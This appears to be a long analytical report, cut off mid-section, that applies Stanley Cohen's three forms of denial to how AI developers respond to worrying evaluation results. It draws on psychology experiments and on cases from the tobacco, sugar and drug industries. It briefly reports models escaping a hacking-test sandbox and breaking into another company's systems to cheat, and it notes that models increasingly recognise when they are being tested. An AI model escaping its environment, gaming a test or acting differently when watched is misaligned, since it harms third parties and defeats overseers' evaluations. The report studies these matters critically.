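# Literal, interpretive and implicatory denial in how AI developers handle alarming evaluation results

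## The three forms of denial, and what an alarming evaluation result is

Sociologists use the word "denial" for the ways in which people avoid taking in or acting on unwelcome information they have received. Stanley Cohen's *States of Denial* (2001), a book about how governments, perpetrators and bystanders respond to evidence of atrocities, gives a widely used account. It distinguishes between denying a fact, denying its meaning, and denying what follows from it. Kari Norgaard, another sociologist, later applied the same three forms to climate change. They are relevant to artificial intelligence because the companies that build the most capable AI models also test them for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, then decide what a worrying result means and whether to release the model anyway.

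Literal denial is asserting that something did not happen or is not true. Cohen's examples from public life are claims that there was no massacre or that the witnesses are all lying. Here the term also covers acting as if a finding did not exist, for instance by leaving it out of a report.

In interpretive denial, people accept that something happened but give it a different meaning. Officials speak of "moderate physical pressure" where others see torture, or of a population transfer where others see forced expulsion. People often do this through euphemism and technical jargon, which place the event in a less troubling category.

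In what Cohen called implicatory denial, a person accepts both the fact and its usual meaning but refuses the action or responsibility that would normally follow. For example, a passenger on the underground sees a mugging, knows that it is a mugging, and decides that stepping in is not a citizen's job.

Cohen met all three forms of denial in the responses to a single report. In 1990 he began working with Daphna Golan, research director of the Israeli human rights organisation B'Tselem, on allegations that interrogators were torturing Palestinian detainees. The official and mainstream replies were that it did not happen, that the organisation was biased or gullible, that something did happen but was not torture, and that it was in any case justified. Liberals were uneasy, but soon began to say that nothing could change before a political settlement. The findings received enormous press coverage,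 and then public discussion died down again. The experience made Cohen wonder whether there was a point beyond which more and better information would have no effect. Acknowledgement, his word for the opposite of denial, therefore requires people to respond to a finding as well as believe it.

### Denials that are true, and denials that nobody quite makes

A denial in Cohen's sense may be correct. Governments and individuals sometimes say truthfully that an event did not occur, and sometimes they lie. Cohen was more interested in the state between the two, in which people half know something and avoid finding out the rest. He also accepted that implicatory denial can be reasonable. It might be quite stupid to try to stop a mugging, and he criticized people who know what they should do, have the means to do it and run no risk.

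This creates a difficulty that Cohen called the denial paradox. An observer who calls "I didn't know" a denial has to assume that the speaker did know. Outsiders can read an AI company's statement about a test, and sometimes the test itself, but they can seldom tell what the people who wrote the statement believed. The labels in this reference therefore describe what a response disputes and do not imply that anyone lied. This reference also uses "interpretive denial" more narrowly than Cohen's book does, only for cases where someone places a finding in a less worrying category than the evidence supports.

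Cohen also classified denial by who does it. Personal denial happens in one person's mind, as when a patient forgets a diagnosis of terminal cancer. Official denial is public and organised, and his main examples are states that cover up famines or massacres. Cultural denial develops without an organiser, as a society reaches unwritten agreements about what its members may openly remember or mention.

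His remarks on institutions fall between these levels, and they fit a company better than any of the three. He wrote that groups in police forces, armies and bureaucracies censor themselves and treat truth-telling as snitching. Organisations also depend on "concerted ignorance", in which people at different levels keep themselves uninformed about what goes on elsewhere. In an AI company, the tester might have read the transcripts, the manager a summary, and the board might have seen only a green square on a chart. Each of them could truthfully say that nobody told them of a serious problem, or that they had passed on everything they were asked for.

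### How developers test models, and who sees the results

An alarming result here means a test result or observed incident suggesting that a model could cause serious harm or that it acts against its developers' intent. These are separate problems. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that a model may obediently help a malicious user, and that another may break rules in an attempt to be helpful. Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could help someone cause severe harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Evidence that a model deceived people, broke rules or exceeded its permissions is a misbehaviour finding. One incident can show both dangerous capability and misbehaviour. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing an internal hacking test had escaped their isolated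 environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test.

The simplest capability test compares a model's answers to a set of questions with those of human experts. Developers also run uplift trials, which compare what novices achieve with and without the model. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic used uplift trials, a public biology benchmark and a test of how far the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Testers have to work at drawing out a model's full ability, since a poorly prompted model scores too low. A newer problem is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from over 100 independent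 experts, says it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which means dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

What a company does with the results depends on its frontier safety framework, a published policy linking levels of ability to safeguards. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve companies with such a policy. Nine set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the developer has said in advance that it will add safeguards or stop. Nine named conditions for holding back a release, and eight for halting development. California's law SB 53 requires large developers to publish such a framework.

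Most thresholds are written descriptions rather than scores. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, for example, is that the model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. xAI and Magic rely more heavily on benchmark scores. At other companies, someone has to decide whether a set of scores shows that the model meets the description, which leaves room for both honest judgement and interpretive denial. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), of the AI Now Institute, object to the thresholds themselves, arguing that societies set the acceptable level of risk for nuclear systems, whereas the AI industry has been advancing its own. On that view, a company could honour its threshold and still have set it in the wrong place.

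The public usually learns of the results from the system card, the report a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and risks. Before release, the few people who know them are the staff who ran the tests, the managers or internal committee who decide what to do, and sometimes the board. Third-party evaluators, outside bodies that test a model or investigate an incident, take part at the developer's invitation. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, using access those companies provided.

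Governments depend on similar goodwill. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports in September that the UK's AI Security Institute would not get to test the two companies' new models, although the institute did later report on a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. The American arrangement is voluntary and concerns hacking ability (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The White House completed that framework in August 2026 but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. So in most cases, the first people to learn of an alarming result work for the company that wants to sell the model.

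### One score and three ways to deny it

Suppose a company tests its models with 200 questions on the biology of dangerous pathogens. It has announced that any model scoring 60% or more will get extra safeguards before release. The new model scores 68%. This threshold is simpler than most real ones, but it lets us compare a denial with a sound objection.

| Form | A denial of the score | A legitimate response that sounds similar |
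|---|---|---|
| Literal | "The grading software must have been too generous." Nobody re-marks the answers, and the system card omits the score. | "The grading software was too generous." Two biologists re-marked all 200 answers without seeing the original marks, and the correct score is 56%. |
| Interpretive | "These questions test textbook knowledge, so the score has no bearing on weapons." The company itself chose them as its measure of weapons risk. | "These questions overstate the practical danger." In a laboratory trial of this model, large enough to detect a worrying effect, novices who used it did no better than novices without it. |
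| Implicatory | "The model is over the line and the risk is real, but a rival will release something similar next month." | "The model is over the line, and the release can go ahead." The promised safeguards are in place, and outside testers have failed to get round them. |

In each row the two speakers use nearly the same words but differ in what they did before speaking. Another common reply is that the score was a fluke, and how plausible that is depends on the number of questions. A score of 68% on 200 questions means 136 correct answers. If the model's true rate were exactly 60%, luck would produce a score at least that high only a little over one time in a hundred. On a test of 50 questions, 68% means 34 correct answers, and luck would produce that or better about one time in six. "It may be noise" is therefore a fair comment only on the shorter test. In either case the company can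 write more questions.

The interpretive row is the hardest to judge because there is evidence on both sides. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts using a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants, in which AI had no significant effect on whether they completed multistage work. The trial gives some support to the argument that written tests overstate practical danger. But it used models from mid-2025, and a null result for those models is weak evidence about much stronger ones.

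The argument about the rival's release might be right, since holding back a second model may prevent little harm if an equally capable one is already public. A company that believes this can write the exception into its policy before it sees an alarming score.

### Four signs of denial

The example gives four signs that a response to an alarming result is denial rather than justified doubt. These signs are this report's, not Cohen's.

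1. The explanation appeared only after the result.
2. The people who offered it would not have accepted it for a welcome result.
3. They did not run an affordable check of it.
4. They changed the criterion to fit.

Late explanations are the weakest evidence of the four. Hardly anyone looks for a fault in grading software until it produces a surprising number, and scientists often explain surprising results after the fact. The timing matters more when someone could have raised the objection from the start. For example, whoever chose the 200 questions knew at the time that they tested textbook knowledge.

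Records can often show whether people would have accepted the same excuse for good news. If last year's model scored 52% with the same software and nobody re-marked its answers, the staff trusted the grader when it suited them. A company that re-marks a sample of every test, whatever the score, can't be accused of this.

The missing check is usually the most telling sign, as long as the company could realistically have run it. A biologist can re-mark 200 answers in a few days. A laboratory trial takes months and a lot of money, so a company that has not run one may not have had time. It can still say that the question is open and apply the safeguards in the meantime.

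A changed criterion is easy to see when the company has published a number. If the threshold moves from 60% to 75% in the week after the test, the reason should be one that would have persuaded people if the model had scored 40%. Revision itself is normal, and all twelve companies in METR's comparison provide for updates to their policies. This sign is no use when the company never set a fixed threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a passage in which Anthropic lists capabilities that might need stronger safeguards and says that it will assess them as it goes "instead of prespecifying particular thresholds". That may be an honest admission of uncertainty, but it leaves outsiders without a fixed standard for judging a later decision.

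The signs concern how people reached a conclusion, so they don't show whether a finding is true, and an explanation that displays all four may still be correct. The same questions apply to those who raise an alarm, since a critic who wants the release stopped may accept a faulty 68% without checking it. Mistakes in either direction do harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma": policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

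### Earlier work on denial and AI

Searches in several wordings, up to December 2026, found no published work that applies Cohen's three forms directly to AI developers. Where a later section calls a company's response literal, interpretive or implicatory denial, that classification is this report's own unless credited to someone else.

The nearest study is *Digitalize and deny* (Plesner and Justesen, 2023), though its stakes were waiting times rather than weapons. Plesner and Justesen spent nearly a year in a unit of a Scandinavian public organisation that was introducing an algorithm to sort callers into types. They quote Cohen on people who register information and ignore its implications. The algorithm was much less accurate than planned, staff often did not notice the icons it put on their screens, and on some workstations nobody had switched it on. Work on a second version went ahead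 regardless. At one meeting a team leader showed a graph of shorter calls, on a slide that included the words "loud applause", and then asked the staff what they were doing differently. The staff put the improvement down to an unusual number of misdirected calls, which they had quickly passed to another unit. Plesner and Justesen conclude that different people ignored the problems in different ways, with no shared plan or common motive, which is close to Cohen's concerted ignorance.

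In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) sorts objections to AI risk in general into six groups: priorities, technical matters, AI safety, ethics, bias and miscellaneous. He notes that denial is often implicit, as when research groups accept the science but do not act on it, which is very nearly implicatory denial. He also quotes Stuart Russell, who divides objectors into those who deny the problem, those who deflect it and those who offer an instant solution. The scheme is weak because Yampolskiy defines denial as unwarranted doubt that contradicts a scientific consensus, and the consensus he describes is largely that of people who already work on AI safety. Comparing a test score with a threshold fixed in advance is a firmer standard, at least for the narrow question of whether a company kept its word.

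The searches found only one interview study of AI risk denial. In *Risk Denial in the Age of AI*, Meier, Fragnière and Dubosson (2026) interviewed a convenience sample of 13 people from finance, technology, public administration and civil society. They classify denial differently, as blaming others, trusting one's own ability to cope or comparing the risk with a more familiar one. Many participants felt powerless and saw the rise of AI as inevitable. The researchers call their findings preliminary, and they did not set out to study AI developers.

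Journalists have mostly used "AI denial" to criticize people outside the AI developers. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* (July 2026) applied the term to commentators who dismissed the Hugging Face attack as a marketing stunt, or as nothing to worry about because software has no intentions. The writer Rutger Bregman, in *An Inconvenient Truth About AI* (2026), applies it to the political left. His summary of climate denial illustrates a changing criterion well: the climate is not warming, then it is warming but not because of us, then it will not be so bad, then it is bad but China is to blame.

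Both uses risk treating disagreement as denial. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to extract the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions that guests reached on the Lex Fridman podcast. On existential risk, opposing guests differed over forecasts and over what causes what, but rarely over present facts. For instance, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and Yampolskiy agree about the current state of the technology but disagree about how fast it will advance and whether people could recover from a failure. The method captures what people said, not why they said it, so it cannot rule out denial in any particular speaker. Still, a manager who accepts the 68% but doubts that it predicts an attack may simply hold a different causal belief, and the four signs are meant to test whether that is the case.

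A more basic objection is that AI companies do not behave like an industry in denial. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, contrasts them with the tobacco companies, which answered unfavourable science by calling for more research. AI companies, Kayser-Bril argues, flood the public with warnings about potential future risks. The contrast is fair for public rhetoric. But a company can be candid about the risks of future systems and still be evasive about a score of 68% on a model due for release next week, because that score may delay the release and a warning about future systems does not.

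## A formal model and laboratory experiments on how people treat bad news

A test score that may delay a release is bad news for everyone whose pay and reputation depend on the AI model, and their colleagues' reactions affect how bad it becomes. In *Groupthink*, the economist Roland Bénabou (2013) built a mathematical model of groups in this position to explain why people in corporate and public disasters so often ignore mounting warnings, as they did at Enron and before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. Everyone in his model sees the same news and chooses whether to take it seriously. He worked out when one person's denial makes the next person's more likely.

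### Payoffs, dread and contagion

In the model, a group works on a joint project. Each member either puts in effort, which has a cost, or stops. Later, each receives

θ × [α × own effort + (1 − α) × average effort of the others]

where θ is the value of the project and α is the share of a person's outcome that depends on their own choice. The rest, 1 − α, measures how closely the members' fates are tied together. Before choosing, everyone sees the same signal. Good news, which has probability q, means that the project has a high value, θH. Bad news means a low value, θL. If θL is below zero, pressing on does harm.

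Bénabou then adds a weight, s, for how much the hope or dread people feel while anticipating an outcome matters to them. Someone with a high s has a reason to treat bad news as good. But doing so leads them to waste effort on a project they should have dropped, and keeping the news out of mind may also be a mental strain.

Whether denial spreads depends on the sign of θL. If θL is negative, colleagues who ignore the warning continue and make the future worse, which makes the truth more painful to accept and each person more inclined to ignore it too. If θL is positive, other people's misplaced optimism is still useful, as it can be in a sports team, and the bad news becomes easier to accept.

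When the following condition holds, and s falls within a certain range, the same news can leave a group in either of two stable states, with everyone realistic or everyone in denial:

(1 − q)(θH − θL) < (1 − α)(−θL)

The right side is the harm each person suffers from other members' denial. The left side shrinks as q rises, so a group that initially thought bad news unlikely meets the condition more easily. Suppose θH is 10, θL is −10 and α is 0.2. When q is 0.9, the left side is 2 and the right side is 8, so both equilibria are possible. Lowering q to 0.55 raises the left side to 9, and the group then has only one equilibrium.

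### A simplified example

This version is far simpler than Bénabou's and keeps only the spread of denial from one person to another. The staff of an AI company learn that a model they are about to release may be dangerous. Anyone who accepts the news feels dread, which lowers their welfare by half the loss they expect. That loss is 2 if their colleagues also accept the news and stop, and 10 if their colleagues press on. Anyone who denies the news feels no dread but loses 3 through mistaken effort.

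| | Colleagues face the truth and stop | Colleagues deny it and press on |
|---|---|---|
| Later loss, whatever the person believes | 2 | 10 |
| Cost of facing the truth (dread) | 1 | 5 |
| Cost of denying it (mistaken effort) | 3 | 3 |
| Cheaper choice | Face the truth | Deny it |
| Total cost of the cheaper choice | 3 | 13 |

Each person does what the others do, and nobody gains by switching alone, so both outcomes are stable. But everyone loses 3 in the realistic group and 13 in the group that denies the news. A lone realist in the second group loses 15, because they suffer the same loss of 13 and also dread it.

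If every colleague who presses on adds an equal share of the loss, the tipping point is one half, and once more than half press on, denial is the better choice for the rest. If the danger is greater, so that the loss is 20 when everyone presses on, the tipping point drops to 22%, and a smaller group of deniers can draw the others into denial. Similarly, in Bénabou's full model, worse news can push a previously realistic group into denial when its members' fates are closely tied, although it can end denial in more loosely tied groups.

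The weight on dread also matters. If dread were only a fifth of the expected loss, facing the truth would bring dread of 0.4 or 2. Both are less than 3, so everyone would face the truth whatever their colleagues did.

### Managers, dissenters and the limits of the model

Staff may lose their jobs if a manager ignores a warning, while the manager loses much less if staff ignore it. Bénabou shows that when this imbalance is large enough, staff adopt the manager's realism or denial and have little influence on the manager. If that is right, recruiting more candid testers would do little good under a manager who did not want to know.

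He also finds that, before any bad news arrives, members of a group with a dangerous project would want to protect dissenters, because people have less reason to ignore a warning they know they will hear again. Once the news has arrived and they have committed themselves, they may refuse to listen. This is an argument for setting up whistle-blower protections before bad news arrives.

His account of the ventures most prone to collective denial fits AI companies quite well. One kind relies on a new and complex technology and usually makes a profit, but carries a small chance of disaster. Another kind has members who cannot easily leave. This fits AI staff less well, at least those whose skills are in demand elsewhere, though the wealth of employees who hold company shares still depends on how the company does.

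Bénabou treats forgetting, discounting and reinterpreting bad news as the same act, so his model covers both what Cohen calls literal denial and what he calls interpretive denial, without distinguishing them. Implicatory denial cannot happen in the basic model, because anyone who accepts that the project is harmful stops working on it. The basic model therefore cannot explain why an employee who believes that an AI system is dangerous would ship it anyway.

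The evidence that people treat good and bad news differently is mixed. Bénabou reviews two sets of experiments in which people received information about how they ranked on an IQ test. They adjusted their beliefs too little after bad news and more accurately after good news. Some paid to avoid learning their exact rank. When the experimenters assigned ranks at random, so that a low rank didn't reflect on anyone's intelligence, people no longer responded differently to good and bad news. But Alexander Coutts (2019), in *Good News and Bad News Are Still News*, found similar patterns of updating whether or not people had a stake in the information, which casts doubt on wishful thinking as the cause.

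### Doubting an unwelcome test result

An experiment by the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez comes close to the situation of a company with an unwelcome score. In *Motivated Skepticism* (1992), they told students that a saliva test would show whether they had a dangerous enzyme deficiency. The students put saliva on a strip of paper, as Decision Science News recounts in *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. Some students believed that a change would mean they were healthy, so the unchanged strip was bad news for them. Others believed the reverse.

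The students with bad news waited longer before accepting that the test was finished, and they rated it as less accurate. About half of them tested themselves again, compared with fewer than one in five of those with good news. In another experiment, students judged a person's intelligence by turning over cards with information about him. Students who liked him kept looking for something favourable. Decision Science News reports that those who disliked him turned over a few cards and stopped.

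Dismissing a sound test as inaccurate because of its result is literal denial, but the students who tested themselves again may have behaved sensibly. Most young people expect to be healthy, so the unwelcome result was also surprising. Suppose that 5% of students have a deficiency and that the test is wrong 10% of the time in either direction. An unfavourable result is then correct only about 32% of the time, while a favourable one is correct more than 99% of the time. Even someone with no feelings about the outcome would recheck only the unfavourable result.

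Other psychologists give reasons to take this defence seriously. Edwards and Smith (1996) discuss how people scrutinise arguments that conflict with their existing beliefs, which may differ from what they want to be true. Kunda (1990) argues that people who want to be accurate also examine information more carefully. MacCoun (1998) describes organized skepticism, the norm that scientists should hold new findings to strict scrutiny through peer review, replication and tests of rival explanations.

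Researchers can tell the two motives apart by giving people different stakes in the same question. Bénabou cites an experiment by Guy Mayraz, who assigned people to be buyers or sellers at a future price and paid them for predicting it accurately. Their predictions still depended on whether they stood to gain from a high or low price. Differences in prior knowledge are unlikely to explain this, because Mayraz assigned the roles.

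A company's records can provide a rougher test if they include a result that was both surprising and welcome, such as a stronger model scoring far lower than its predecessor on questions about dangerous pathogens. A company that investigates this drop as thoroughly as it would a jump is responding to surprise. If it investigates only jumps, wishful thinking is a more likely explanation. The company should also accept the original result if a check confirms it, but the experiment with the saliva strips did not really measure this kind of acceptance.

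### Close calls that people count as successes

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, studied near misses, events in which chance helped to prevent a failure. They asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager with the near miss about the same as the successful one, and gave the manager whose mission failed a different rating from both.

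If an AI model breaks out of its test environment and happens to do no damage, that is a near miss. If people credit the outcome to competence when it was luck, they are engaging in interpretive denial. Repeating this mistake for years can contribute to what the sociologist Diane Vaughan calls normalization of deviance, in which an organisation gradually accepts warning signs as normal because no disaster has followed.

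In later experiments, Dillon and Tinsley found that people who knew about a near miss chose riskier options than people who did not. Those who knew felt safer, though they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. This distinction matters because a safe outcome carries some information about the risk, which a careful person should take into account.

One trial without a failure should usually lower an estimate of risk only slightly. An engineer who thinks a system is equally likely to fail one time in ten or one time in a hundred would estimate the risk at 5.5%. That estimate should fall to about 5.3% after one trial without a failure, and to about 3.5% after ten. A near miss with visible damage may even be a reason to raise the estimate.

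Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) tested the same idea with hurricanes. According to ASIS International's *Prior Near Misses Make People Overconfident in Emergency Situations* (2011), they asked about 100 MBA students and people interested in risk whether they would buy flood insurance for a new house in a hurricane-prone area. Some heard nothing about earlier storms, while others heard about one or more near misses. Those who heard about a near miss were less likely to say they would buy insurance.

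The way people describe a near miss affects how cautious others are afterwards. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that had not occurred. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, written for workplace safety professionals, distinguishes accounts that stress resilience from those that stress vulnerability. People take fewer precautions after hearing an account of the first kind, such as "our safeguards held", but not after hearing "we were lucky". Sometimes the safeguards did hold, and whoever writes the incident report then needs to establish which one stopped the event and whether it would do so again.

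Much of this evidence comes from the same small group of researchers, but Samuel Kirshner's *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events* (2021) provides some independent support. His four studies linked risky choices after near misses to neglect of base rates, meaning how often such events normally end in failure. He attributed this neglect partly to how concretely people think about an event. SIPS's *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025) repeated 20 published studies of the theory with larger samples, and 19 failed to replicate. The audit weakens Kirshner's explanation more than it weakens the finding that near misses can reassure people.

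### Choosing not to know

People can also avoid bad news by not asking for it. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007), participants chose between option A, which paid them $6, and option B, which paid them $5. One option would give a stranger $1 and the other would give the stranger $5, but participants did not know which was which. They could find out for free by clicking a button.

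Some participants saw all the payments from the start. When A left the stranger with $1, 74% of them gave up a dollar and chose B. Other participants had to click to see all the payments, and 44% did not. In this second group, fair choices fell to 37% when the two people's interests conflicted.

One objection to the original experiment was that clicking takes a little effort and delays the end. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, a comment on that experiment, Larson and Capra (2009) removed this difference by having participants open one of two folders, marked "reveal" or "do not reveal". Even the experimenters could not tell who had opened which. The sample was small, with 54 students, only half of whom made the decisions. Of those who could choose whether to see the information, 53% chose not to. With full information, 78% of choices were fair, compared with 22% without it.

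Later studies confirm that many people behave this way. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023), a meta-analysis of 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants, found that 40% avoided easily available information about how their choice affected others, and that altruistic choices fell by 15.6 percentage points. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) counted 14 studies that used the original type of game. Overall, 45% of participants stayed ignorant, but the rate ranged from 16% to 73%.

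That range is too wide to treat 40% as a fixed share of people who would rather not know. Grossman and Hua also describe studies that found no effect, including some with Norwegian participants and some about charitable donations. In one experiment, ignorance became less common when participants had to choose actively whether to see the information, and rarer still when they would see it unless they opted out. Some participants may not have been paying attention, while others may have stayed ignorant on purpose and would have looked if ignorance had given them no excuse.

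Chosen ignorance comes closest to Cohen's literal denial, since the person acts as if the unwelcome fact did not exist, but the fit is inexact because there is no finding yet to deny. The motive can resemble that of implicatory denial, because someone who never learns about a harm can tell themselves that they had no duty to prevent it. A manager who doesn't ask to see the transcripts behind a worrying summary might be avoiding a duty in this way, or might just be busy. The manager will find it harder to claim ignorance if a colleague has already sent the transcripts.

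### Keeping bad news from others

Even when somebody knows the bad news, it still has to reach the person who can act on it. In *On Reluctance to Communicate Undesirable Information*, Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser (1970) gave students a message telling another participant to phone home at once. Some students learned that good news was waiting for him, and others that bad news was. Students were more likely to mention the kind of news when it was good. Rosen and Tesser named this reluctance the MUM effect, from "keeping mum about undesirable messages".

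In *The Reluctance to Transmit Bad News*, Charles Bond and Evan Anderson (1987) studied why people hesitate to deliver bad news. In their experiment, students told another person how that person had done on an intelligence test. The students had not caused the result and would probably never meet the recipient again. They still took about twice as long to deliver a bad result as a good one when the recipient could see them, but not when the recipient couldn't. This suggests that they were concerned about how they would look, rather than privately distressed by the news.

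Leaving a finding unreported has the same effect as literal denial, even if the person who keeps quiet believes it. In a company, the effect could build up through several layers. If four people in a chain each independently had an 80% chance of passing on a warning, it would reach the top about 41% of the time. We cannot infer the true figure for any company from the experiments. An employee reporting to a manager may fear for their job, but may also have a duty to report, which no student in the experiments had.

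### Waiting for somebody else to act

Bibb Latané and John Darley (1968), in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, asked male students to fill in a questionnaire while smoke came into the room through a vent. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. When two accomplices of the experimenters were in the room and ignored it, only one student in ten reported it. Someone reported it in 38% of groups of three ordinary participants. If students in these groups had been as likely to report it as students who were alone, someone would have done so in about 98% of groups.

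Those who did nothing often explained the smoke as steam or vapour from the air conditioning, which is interpretive denial. They apparently took the others' calm as evidence that there was no fire. A group may dismiss a warning in this way even if nobody in it feels much dread. For example, each person at a meeting may be privately worried and take everyone else's silence as reassurance. Bénabou deliberately left this process out of his model by giving everyone the same information.

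A second experiment from the same year is closer to implicatory denial. In Darley and Latané's *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, students heard over an intercom what seemed to be another participant having a seizure. Before the seizure ended, 85% of those who believed nobody else could hear it had gone for help, compared with 62% of those who thought one other person was listening and 31% of those who thought four others were. Many who stayed in their rooms were upset and asked afterwards whether the victim was all right. They had understood that it was an emergency, but with others listening they did not feel solely responsible for helping.

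Later research supports the bystander effect for individuals but is more hopeful about groups. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer et al., 2011) pooled studies with more than 7,700 participants and confirmed that people help less when others are present, though the effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies. *Would I Be Helped?* (Philpot et al., 2020) examined security footage of 219 public conflicts. At least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten, and someone was more likely to help when more people were present. Similarly, each of fifty employees may feel less responsible for a finding than a lone employee would, but one of them may still speak up.

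### What small stakes and student samples cannot show

A fair choice in the wiggle-room game cost a participant one dollar. Delaying a model may cost an AI company months of revenue, which could make denial more tempting. But the consequences of being wrong are also much greater, and companies have specialists, written procedures and time to reconsider, all of which could make denial less likely. The experiments don't show which influences are stronger, so their percentages are not estimates of how often companies deny bad news. Most participants also decided among strangers in a single session, whereas employees work together for years.

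The experimenters also knew that the saliva test was fake and which payment would harm the other participant. Anyone who studies a company lacks this advantage, because specialists may honestly disagree about what a model can do even after a real evaluation.

The reliance on student samples is a less serious limitation for the research on near misses than for the other experiments. NASA staff took part in the study of project managers, and Dolan (2019) reports similar research on pilots, who may learn the wrong lessons from close calls because they judge a decision by its outcome. Experience in a risky occupation is evidently not enough to prevent this mistake. According to AIHA, safety professionals routinely see near misses as warnings, but few other people do.

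Studies of financial professionals provide some evidence at higher stakes. Bénabou cites one in which fund managers traded more actively after a year of good results but did not cut back after a bad one. In another, managers who worked in the mortgage securities business were more likely to buy a house at the peak of the American housing bubble than property lawyers or financial analysts who covered other industries. They were also slower to sell when prices began to fall. Since they were spending their own money, they probably believed what they were telling their clients. But we cannot tell from the purchases alone whether they ignored the warnings or weighed them honestly and got the forecast wrong.

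## Company archives, trial records and fieldwork from climate change and public health

Internal papers can be better evidence of what people believed than their house purchases. Lawsuits, journalists and regulators have opened the files of several industries that learned something unwelcome about their own products, so researchers can compare what staff wrote to one another with what the company published or did. The cases here cover the sugar, tobacco, drug and oil industries, and a Norwegian village whose residents had nothing to hide but still did not act on what they knew.

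### Results that stayed inside the sugar and tobacco industries

In 1968 the industry-funded Sugar Research Foundation began paying for an experiment on rats at the University of Birmingham. Kearns, Apollonio and Glantz (2017), in *Sugar industry sponsorship of germ-free rodent studies linking sucrose to hyperlipidemia*, reconstructed the experiment, known as Project 259, from internal documents. The foundation wanted to know whether gut bacteria explained why sugar and starch seemed to affect blood fats differently. W.F.R. Pover, who led the project, therefore used both ordinary rats and rats raised in isolators without gut bacteria.

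An early result was that the urine of rats on a basic, starchy diet contained more of a substance that inhibits the enzyme beta-glucuronidase than the urine of rats fed on sugar. Other scientists had already linked high levels of this enzyme to bladder cancer. In August 1970, Pover reported that germ-free rats on a high-sugar diet had far lower levels of triglycerides, a type of blood fat, than rats on the basic diet. He planned to give the same rats gut bacteria, and wrote that if their triglycerides then rose, this would prove that the bacteria were responsible.

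Pover needed about 12 more weeks of funding. The foundation had already provided $29,304 over 27 months, so at that rate those weeks would have cost about $3,000. In September John Hickson, who ran the foundation's research, told industry executives that the value of the project was "nil", and the foundation let the funding lapse. Kearns and colleagues could find no published results from the project.

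Leaving the existing results unreported was literal denial in the sense used here. Ending the experiment was closer to chosen ignorance, as when people decline to click a button that would show how their decision affects a stranger. The industry had a reason to prefer ignorance, since in October 1969 American regulators had removed cyclamates, a rival sweetener, from their list of safe ingredients because rats fed large amounts developed bladder tumours.

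Even so, the foundation's motive is an inference. Kearns and colleagues accept that it is unclear why the results never appeared. Pover might have failed to find another funder, or he might have finished the work and had nothing publishable. Doubts about the study's quality do not seem to explain the foundation's decision, because an internal report of 1974 accepted the finding about bacteria. The cancer result is much weaker, since a difference in an enzyme inhibitor in preliminary work on rats is far from showing that sugar causes cancer in people.

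According to Kearns and colleagues, tobacco companies often studied the health effects of smoking decades ahead of other scientists, and they too did not publish results that went against their interests. They also issued public denials that their own staff had already contradicted in writing. In February 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed the medical literature and concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. Eleven months later Reynolds and other manufacturers published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", a newspaper advertisement in which they said they believed their products were not injurious to health.

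The documents on nicotine show that judging a company's denial requires knowing what public health authorities said at the time. In 1963 Addison Yeaman, the chief lawyer at Brown & Williamson, wrote in an internal memo that nicotine was addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it. In 1964 the US Surgeon General classed smoking as a habit rather than an addiction. If Brown & Williamson had denied addiction that year, it would have contradicted its own lawyer but agreed with the leading public health report. The Surgeon General reversed this judgement in 1988, so the company's chief executive could no longer rely on it when he and six other tobacco executives told a congressional hearing in 1994 that they believed nicotine was not addictive.

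### Vioxx and the naproxen explanation

The dispute over Merck's painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) was mostly about what a finding meant. Older painkillers such as naproxen block two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-2 relieves pain and inflammation, while blocking COX-1 can damage the stomach but also makes blood less likely to clot. Vioxx blocks COX-2 and has little effect on COX-1.

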